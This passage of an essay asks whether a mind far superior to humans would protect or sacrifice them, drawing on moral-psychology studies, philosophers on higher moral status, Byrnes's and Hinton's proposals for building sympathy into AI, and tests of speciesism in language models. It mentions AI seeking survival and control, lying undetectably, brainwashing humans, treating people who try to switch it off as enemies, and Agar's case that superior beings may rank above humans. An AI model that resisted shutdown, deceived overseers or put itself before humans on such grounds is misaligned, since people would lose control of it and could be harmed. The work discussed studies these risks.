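| Causing pain | Less bad than for a person, roughly in line with how much it seems to feel | People think the same cut hurts a child more; no direct comparison of how wrong it is | Worse than for any of six animals |
| Painless killing | Less bad than for a person, partly because a dog isn't human | Less bad than torturing the child; no comparison with killing an adult | Worse than for any of six animals |
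| Killing ten to save a hundred | 4.35 | No separate average | 2.85 for "humans," with no age given |
| Confinement for its own good | No ratings | No ratings | No ratings |

The gaps in the child's column matter most, because the typecasting reply depends on the child. In one study, Caviola and colleagues did ask about sacrificing children as well as adults. Participants who disapproved more of sacrificing one also disapproved more of sacrificing the other, with a correlation of 0.95, so the researchers combined the answers into a single average of 3.28. This suggests that people apply much the same principle to both, but the correlation would be just as high if everyone rated sacrificing children a point lower than sacrificing adults.

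No experiment here asked about confinement, and the studies of charity and sugary drinks concern much smaller restrictions, so the best evidence is how people behave. They keep dogs behind fences and forbid six-year-olds to cross the road alone to keep them safe, but they would call the police if someone locked up a healthy adult for that reason. Caviola and colleagues similarly note that most people accept well-run zoos but would find imprisoning innocent humans repugnant, even if the prisoners were happy.

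Medical research puts adults, children and animals in a different order. According to Myers and colleagues, the rules for animal research emphasize comfort and care, while the main concern for human subjects is informed consent. An adult can agree to take part in a painful study, but researchers may use a dog even though it can't agree. A child can't give consent either, but Caviola and colleagues report that most Western countries almost completely forbid research that exposes children to more than minimal risk. So the law protects a child's body more strictly than an adult's but gives the child less say.

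Children are much better protected than dogs, even though both depend on others to make their decisions. People may protect children partly because they see them as patients. *How Does the Mind Grow?* reports that adults in six countries think fear, hunger and pain develop earlier than the ability to reflect. But dogs also seem able to feel without being able to reflect, and people are more willing to sacrifice dogs than children. The child's extra protection must come from something else, such as being human, being loved by a family or having a future as an adult.

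Parents who overrule a six-year-old expect to do it less every year. They want the child to learn to cross the road alone, and they would worry if this never happened. Nobody expects a dog to become independent in this way. Adult humans in the care of a superior mind would be more like the dog, because they have already grown up and would have no obvious way to catch up with that mind.

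## Would a mind far above ours see humans as patients?

People take good care of dogs partly because they think dogs can feel. It is harder to say whether a superior mind would think the same of humans, because every observer in these experiments was an ordinary person. Most judged someone much like themselves, such as a teacher, a chief executive or a man in his twenties. Those who judged a five-year-old were far more capable than the child, but every adult was once a child, and a superior mind may never have been anything like a human.

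The widest gaps in ability were between people and animals. An ant's mind is far simpler than a person's, perhaps as far below it as a person's would be below a superior mind. The ratings of animals don't look like typecasting. In the study of killing and torture, students saw less feeling in a dog than in a person and less still in an ant, and they condemned harm to the ant least. A superior mind that followed the same pattern would see less feeling in humans than in itself. But an ant may well feel less than a dog, so the students could have been right. A superior mind could study human brains much more closely than most students have studied ants, so it might not have to rely on impressions.

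### Saints do not feel less pain

Typecasting seems to be partly a mistake. Participants in Gray and Wegner's surveys expected broken glass to hurt people less if those people had done great good or great evil, but such deeds don't change the nerves in a person's feet. If the effect comes from misperceiving others, an observer who perceives them more accurately should show less of it. A superior mind might then not tend to see humans as especially sensitive just because they can do less than it can.

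The story about the train supports this argument, because participants thought David was more sensitive beside a heroic pilot than beside an orphan, though his companion couldn't have changed how sensitive he was. Gray and Wegner compare this contrast effect to other kinds of perception, but they don't call it an error. Gray and Schein write that people's perceptions of other minds generally match objective tests of mental ability but can diverge widely from them.

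However, some links between intelligence and suffering are real. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) describes several reasons why the same pain can be worse for one being than another. Pain interrupts whatever else someone could be doing, and a person usually has more to interrupt than a simple animal does. Pain can also damage the rest of a long life, as childhood abuse often does. Both effects make pain worse for the more capable being. Understanding the cause of a pain can make it easier or harder to bear. A toddler getting a vaccination doesn't know that the pain will be over in a second, but an adult can lie awake dreading an operation.

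An accurate observer might therefore see a trade-off in a few cases and the reverse in many others. A superior mind that could feel pain might correctly conclude that an hour of its own pain did more damage than an hour of a human's, because it could have done much more with the hour.

A superior mind might also make the same mistake as people. Knowing that two lines are the same length doesn't stop one of them from looking longer. A mind with the same mental shortcuts as ours might get the same impressions, although it would be better at correcting for them. Impressions of feelings are harder to check than impressions of lines, because nobody can directly measure someone else's pain. Gray and Schein think this makes questions such as whether animals feel pain ultimately unanswerable.

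Humans would lose little if a superior mind didn't typecast weaker minds as more sensitive to pain. People tend to think that a cut hurts a child more than an adult, but someone who saw no difference would still think it hurt both. A more accurate observer would also avoid mistakes that have harmed the weak, such as the belief that newborns can't feel pain properly. If accuracy were all that mattered, humans would probably be better off with an observer who didn't typecast.

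### Sympathy without the mistake

Concern for those who suffer doesn't require overestimating how much they suffer. A nurse who knows exactly how much a burn hurts will still treat it. Some philosophers think a given amount of pain matters equally whatever the sufferer's intelligence. McMahan quotes Peter Singer's remark that "pain is pain," and David DeGrazia's question of how intelligence could make a difference. If they are right, a superior mind that saw that humans can feel pain would have a reason to spare them, even if it didn't think they were unusually sensitive.

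McMahan finds this persuasive when the pain is extreme. McMahan's own kidney stones at times left no room for any other thought, and a dog or a chimpanzee could presumably be in almost the same state. Suppose a stranger who could relieve only one of them, McMahan or the animal, tossed a coin and helped the animal. McMahan might complain that humans should look after each other, but doubts that anyone could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored a person's higher standing. By the same reasoning, a human in agony would deserve the same chance of relief as a superior mind in agony.

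But McMahan eventually leans toward the view that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than the same suffering in a person. The argument starts with an imaginary creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires or expectations. If an identical creature took its place, nothing of value would be lost. McMahan finds it hard to believe that a pain in this creature matters as much as the same pain in a person, who has much more to their life than the capacity to feel it. If so, how much a pain matters depends partly on who feels it.

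McMahan suggests that moral standing might multiply the importance of suffering. Suppose the creature's suffering has a badness of −100 and a person's has a badness of −90. If the person's standing doubles the importance of their suffering, it counts as −180, so helping the person is more important. The creature's suffering still counts in full, at −100, because in this version a multiplier is never less than 1.

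McMahan doesn't discuss beings above persons, but the arithmetic extends easily to them. If a superior mind's suffering were multiplied by 4, any suffering worse than −45 would take priority over the person's −180. Human pain would always count for something, but the superior mind's pain could take priority even if it were only half as bad.

These arguments all concern what a mind ought to care about. A superior mind could understand them better than any philosopher and still have no wish to act on them. Its actions would depend on its motives, and therefore on how it came to exist.

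### Building sympathy into a machine

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to work out where human kindness comes from and whether engineers could copy it. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem picks up knowledge and skills from experience. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, sets the goals and rewards that shape this learning. If this is right, improving the learning subsystem would make a mind smarter but not necessarily kinder. A mind far more intelligent than ours could see humans as patients, pets or raw material, depending on its steering subsystem.

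In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines an AI that learns as a brain does but is indifferent to human welfare, and considers fixing it by adding two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to suffer. Approval Reward makes them want friends and idols to think well of them, and over time it gives them pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy seeing enemies suffer and sometimes want to pick fights with them, so an artificial mind could in principle be kinder than the people who designed it.

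None of these drives makes a being seem more sensitive because it is less capable, and a lack of ability could even reduce sympathy. In *Social drives 1*, a 2025 post, Byrnes lists reasons people may fail to sympathize with someone who is suffering. They may not be paying attention, may wrongly think the person is doing fine, or may see the person as an enemy, as not really a person, or as unimportant. Byrnes thinks the brain multiplies sympathy by how much seems to be at stake, so people feel less for someone who doesn't matter to them.

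An infant is helpless but very important to its parents. Humans might be both helpless and unimportant to a superior mind, more like strangers than infants. They might also look like enemies, especially if they tried to switch it off. The experiments in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* suggest that people tend to give less moral standing to those who do harm, and a mind with human instincts might do the same. Leaving out the hostile drives should make it less likely to treat humans as enemies, but it wouldn't make humans seem more important.

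Sympathy can also lead people to ignore suffering. Watching a friend suffer is unpleasant, so helping brings relief, but so does looking away or deciding that the friend isn't so badly off. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always do this than that they sometimes do. They may resist partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and partly because love or anxiety makes it hard to look away. A designer who copied only sympathy into a machine might get a mind that is very good at not noticing suffering.

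Too much sympathy could be just as bad. A mind that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes uses this example to show why sympathy needs something to oppose it. It is also an extreme case of treating humans as patients, since the mind looks after their feelings but ignores their wishes. In humans, Approval Reward usually prevents this, because people take pride in respecting what others want.

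It is unclear whether this would still work in a mind much more powerful than everyone else. Byrnes argues both sides, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that people often behave well because they might get caught if they didn't. A superior mind could lie with no realistic chance of being found out, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash humans into admiring it. The optimist replies that people can be proud of their honesty even in private, and can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

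Byrnes concludes that kindness can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a mind with the right motives. Lee is weak evidence for this because, as Byrnes accepts, Lee never had absolute power. Every human ruler has needed other people, so history has no example of the imbalance that could exist between humans and a mind far above ours.

Engineers would also have to find the machine's concepts of human emotions and connect them to its rewards, and Byrnes says that nobody has a complete model of those emotions. Byrnes is inclined to tune such a system to care specifically about people, so animals would do well only to the extent that people wanted them to. This approach wouldn't need typecasting, because the machine would be designed to care about humans whether or not they seemed helpless. But Byrnes doubts that any of this would be enough, calls the better plans "doomed" instead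 of "super-doomed," and expects human extinction in the scenario the post describes.

### Mothers and babies

The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has proposed something similar in much simpler terms. In August 2025, Fortune reported his suggestion that technology companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect humans as a mother protects her baby. Hinton expects intelligent AI agents to develop the goals of staying alive and getting more control, and he doubts that humans could keep such systems submissive. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

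Hinton was still making this argument in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026. A critical article in TechCentral.ie (2026) that April describes the proposal as the sort of line that goes viral because it sounds like a parable. Futurism calls the theory strange. Neither remark shows that Hinton is wrong, but the comparison has some serious problems.

A baby has little control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't choose where the family lives or what happens to it next. Hinton has also warned that a superintelligent AI could handle humans as an adult handles a three-year-old, by offering them sweets. Mothers do this too, so the relationship that is supposed to keep humans safe closely resembles the one Hinton uses to illustrate the danger. The main difference is that the mother cares about the child, and the comparison doesn't explain how to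 make a machine care.

Human parents care for their children for reasons that have little to do with a difference in intelligence. Parents who neglected their infants left fewer descendants, so parents today have inherited strong reactions to a baby's face and cry. Looking after a baby every day strengthens the attachment. Byrnes suspects that love depends on a different brain circuit from sympathy. Relatives and neighbors also notice when a child is hungry or dirty, so even a reluctant parent has reasons to do better.

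Helplessness isn't enough to produce parental care, since people don care less for the baby next door than for their own. Most would rescue a neighbour's baby from a fire, but few would get up for it every night. Parents also go on loving children who grow up to be cleverer than they are, which would be odd if their love depended on seeing the child as incapable. Adoptive parents show that people can love a child who doesn't share their genes, but they still have the same instincts as other humans, and they chose to have a child.

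A designed system would have none of this unless someone built it in. It would have no ancestors that raised young, no childhood to remember, and perhaps no equals who would disapprove if it neglected humans. Designers might be able to supply substitutes, and Byrnes has tried to describe what they could be in work on rewards. But a machine that reacted to human faces and voices with something like affection might also react that way to dolls or videos. If it learned to want happy faces, it could find easier ways to get them than helping people.

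Hinton thinks that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want humans to die. This is plausible. Few parents would take a pill that stopped them from loving their children, even to gain more free time. But a mind might protect a flawed instinct for the same reason. If it loved humans the way some parents love babies, and was sorry to see them become independent, it wouldn't want to change that either.

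According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton said in one of his slides that an AI with maternal instincts would want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential." That is better than wanting only to keep humans comfortable, since a person's potential includes making choices. But it leaves the AI to decide how limited that potential is. Parents who underestimate a child can hold the child back even with the best intentions, and the child can prove them wrong only by becoming more capable than they expected.

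### Could a superior mind be right to sacrifice humans?

A mother who loves her baby doesn't ask whether it has lower moral standing than she has. A superior mind that acted on moral arguments might ask exactly that, and some philosophers think it could have good reason to put itself first. (They usually call this moral status, but here it means the same as moral standing.)

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks that moral standing stops rising once a being is a person, roughly a being that can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. In his view, all persons therefore have equal standing, and improving someone's reasoning would make them cleverer without raising their standing. Buchanan also points out that nobody has managed to say what a being would need to have higher standing than a person.

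Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, accepts that all existing persons are equal but argues that this doesn't rule out a higher moral status. Agar compares moral standing to the classes at a Spanish school. Students with very different abilities can be in the intermediate class together, but one who learns a great deal more will move up to the advanced class. Similarly, all humans might be in one class without that class being the highest.

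Agar also explains why nobody can describe the next class. If belonging to it requires a better kind of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, and so would already belong. Agar therefore argues that humans should defer to the judgment of more capable beings, as students of mathematics defer to better mathematicians. Agar expects such beings to conclude that they have higher standing. Rocks, sentient animals and persons are already three levels, and reasoning can improve indefinitely, so it would be surprising if there were never a fourth.

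Three levels are little evidence to reason from, especially since persons drew the boundaries and put themselves at the top. The advice to defer is also risky. A student can ask a mathematician for the proof and, with enough work, check it, but on Agar's account humans could never check the reasoning that put them in a lower class. Agar requires the superior beings to be sincere, but the students who saw less mind in a cow when they expected to eat beef were probably sincere too, so sincerity isn't much protection against self-interest.

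If superior beings did have higher standing, they might be entitled to sacrifice humans. Agar reports that McMahan argues even persons don't have absolute protection from being sacrificed. Most people would accept the deaths of a few workers at a nuclear plant if this were the only way to stop the reactor from destroying a town. McMahan infers that this protection comes in degrees, so a being above persons could have more of it. Saving a certain number of humans might then justify killing one human but not one superior being.

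Such emergencies are rare, and Agar worries more about what superior beings could gain from sacrificing humans. People don't allow lethal experiments on a few humans to find cures for many others, but they do allow them on rhesus monkeys. This may be because humans can reason about what to do, or because humans have the highest standing of anyone involved. Only the first reason would still hold if superior beings existed. Agar prefers the second explanation, pointing out that when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to help human patients, the lower being serves the higher one.

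But these examples fit the first explanation just as well. Neither a carrot nor a monkey is a person, so a rule that protects every being capable of reasoning about its actions would also permit both. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a case in which one kind of person had higher standing than another. No such case exists, and the history of people claiming to be a higher kind of person gives us reason to distrust such claims.

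Agar assumes that superior beings would treat humans exactly as humans deserve. In this scenario, the superior beings would sacrifice humans without being cruel, prejudiced or mistaken. Agar concludes that humans should avoid creating such beings, since nobody has a duty to create a being whose needs would come before everyone else's.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees that such beings are possible but questions whether humans would be worse off. Agar's main evidence is that monkeys are worse off because humans exist. But people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's superior beings would never mistreat humans. The right comparison is a world where people treat monkeys only as morality allows. If morality requires people to compensate monkeys generously for any harm, monkeys there might be no worse off than if humans had never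 existed.

Douglas's other argument could be sound, but it offers less comfort to those who would be harmed. Douglas imagines a world with all the animals that exist now but no people, and a godlike observer who can add some. People would make life worse for the animals, but many people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doesn't think it would clearly be wrong to add them. For the same reason, it might be right to create superior beings even if humans suffered for it.

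McMahan thinks moral standing rises gradually with mental capacities. In one case he describes, a 20-year-old will die without a transplant in the next twelve hours. Surgeons could take the organ from a healthy young pig with ten good years ahead of it, or secretly kill a terminally ill person who has a few days left and has refused to give up their life. McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, even though it would lose far more good life. If standing kept rising above the human level, similar reasoning could favor killing a healthy young human over a superior mind with only days to live.

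McMahan admits that this gradual view has a serious problem. People differ in their mental capacities, so a scale precise enough to rank a chimpanzee above a cow should also rank some people above others. Most people would reject that, which is a reason to prefer a threshold like Buchanan's. But human development and evolution don't seem to include a moment when a being suddenly acquires the full standing of a person. McMahan leaves the problem unsolved. He also finds it hard to believe that an animal's suffering could matter much less than a person's, even if its life matters much less. On that view, a superior mind would have strong reasons not to hurt humans but weaker reasons not to kill them.

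### What language models choose

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models dilemmas in which two individuals were dying of the same disease and there was only enough medicine for one. Each individual was a human or a chimpanzee with either high or low cognitive ability, and all had the same capacity to suffer. The models, released between June 2024 and May 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The researchers put each question to each model 50 times and compared the answers with those of 296 Americans in an earlier study.

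| Who is dying | Americans favored | Language models favored |
|---|---|---|
| A human and an equally able chimpanzee | The human | Neither (all seven) |
| A human and a more able chimpanzee | The human | The chimpanzee (five), neither (two) |
| A human and a less able chimpanzee | The human | The human (six of seven) |
| Two of the same species, one more able | The more able one, slightly | The more able one, strongly (nearly all) |

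The Americans' choices mostly followed species, while the models' mostly followed intelligence. This weakens the case that an artificial mind would protect humans because they are less capable. A human would be the less able patient beside a superior mind, and most of these models gave the medicine to the more able one. However, the dilemmas were about saving lives, not preventing pain. The capacity to suffer was also always the same, so the dilemmas don't show how the models would weigh it against intelligence.

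The descriptions may also have pushed the models toward this answer. The patients differed only in species and cognitive ability, so cognitive ability must have looked important. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that the models might give just as much weight to something clearly irrelevant if a question drew attention to it. They also assume the models had seen these surveys in training. A model could therefore have recognized a test for prejudice against animals and given the answer philosophers would approve of.

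The same models answered very differently when asked whether to save one human or a boatload of dogs or pigs from sinking boats. They nearly always saved the human, even when the other boat held 100 animals. American adults favored humans less strongly, and children aged five to nine much less. The models could still have been going by intelligence, since most humans are more intelligent than most dogs. If so, they chose to save the more intelligent life even over a hundred less intelligent ones. A superior mind that reasoned this way might save one of its own kind before a hundred humans.

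The models' general opinions didn't predict these choices. The models let more animals drown than people did, but expressed less prejudice against animals. On a seven-point scale measuring agreement with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to," the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3, and American adults averaged about 3.6.

In a larger test, the researchers showed 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things for humans to use, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. The models recognized 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% of them morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur (49%) much more often than for meat (28%). The researchers also had four models continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models continued the sentences neutrally or approvingly about 59% of the time when the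 animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but refused 95% of the time when they were cats, dogs or dolphins.

Such a sharp distinction between pigs and dogs would be hard to defend on the basis of intelligence or capacity to suffer, but it matches what people in Western countries eat. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) had already argued that the text used to train language models reflects people's admiration for higher mental abilities and, even more, their habit of denying that animals have minds. The models' answers are therefore largely evidence of how humans see animals, which the experiments with human participants measured more directly.

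These models' choices are much weaker evidence of how a superior mind would see humans. The models were not far above a human adult, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. They compared humans with animals rather than with themselves, and had nothing to lose by saving either. A superior mind might learn from something other than human writing, or might reject what it learned from that writing, as people sometimes reject what their parents taught them.

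But a superior mind could develop from language models like these and keep some of their habits. The tests give little reason to expect that greater ability would correct them, since the more capable of the 17 models weren't consistently more likely to condemn the mistreatment of animals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% of the statements morally wrong, while its successors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, judged 19% and 21% that way. The rate also fell with each new version of Gemini.
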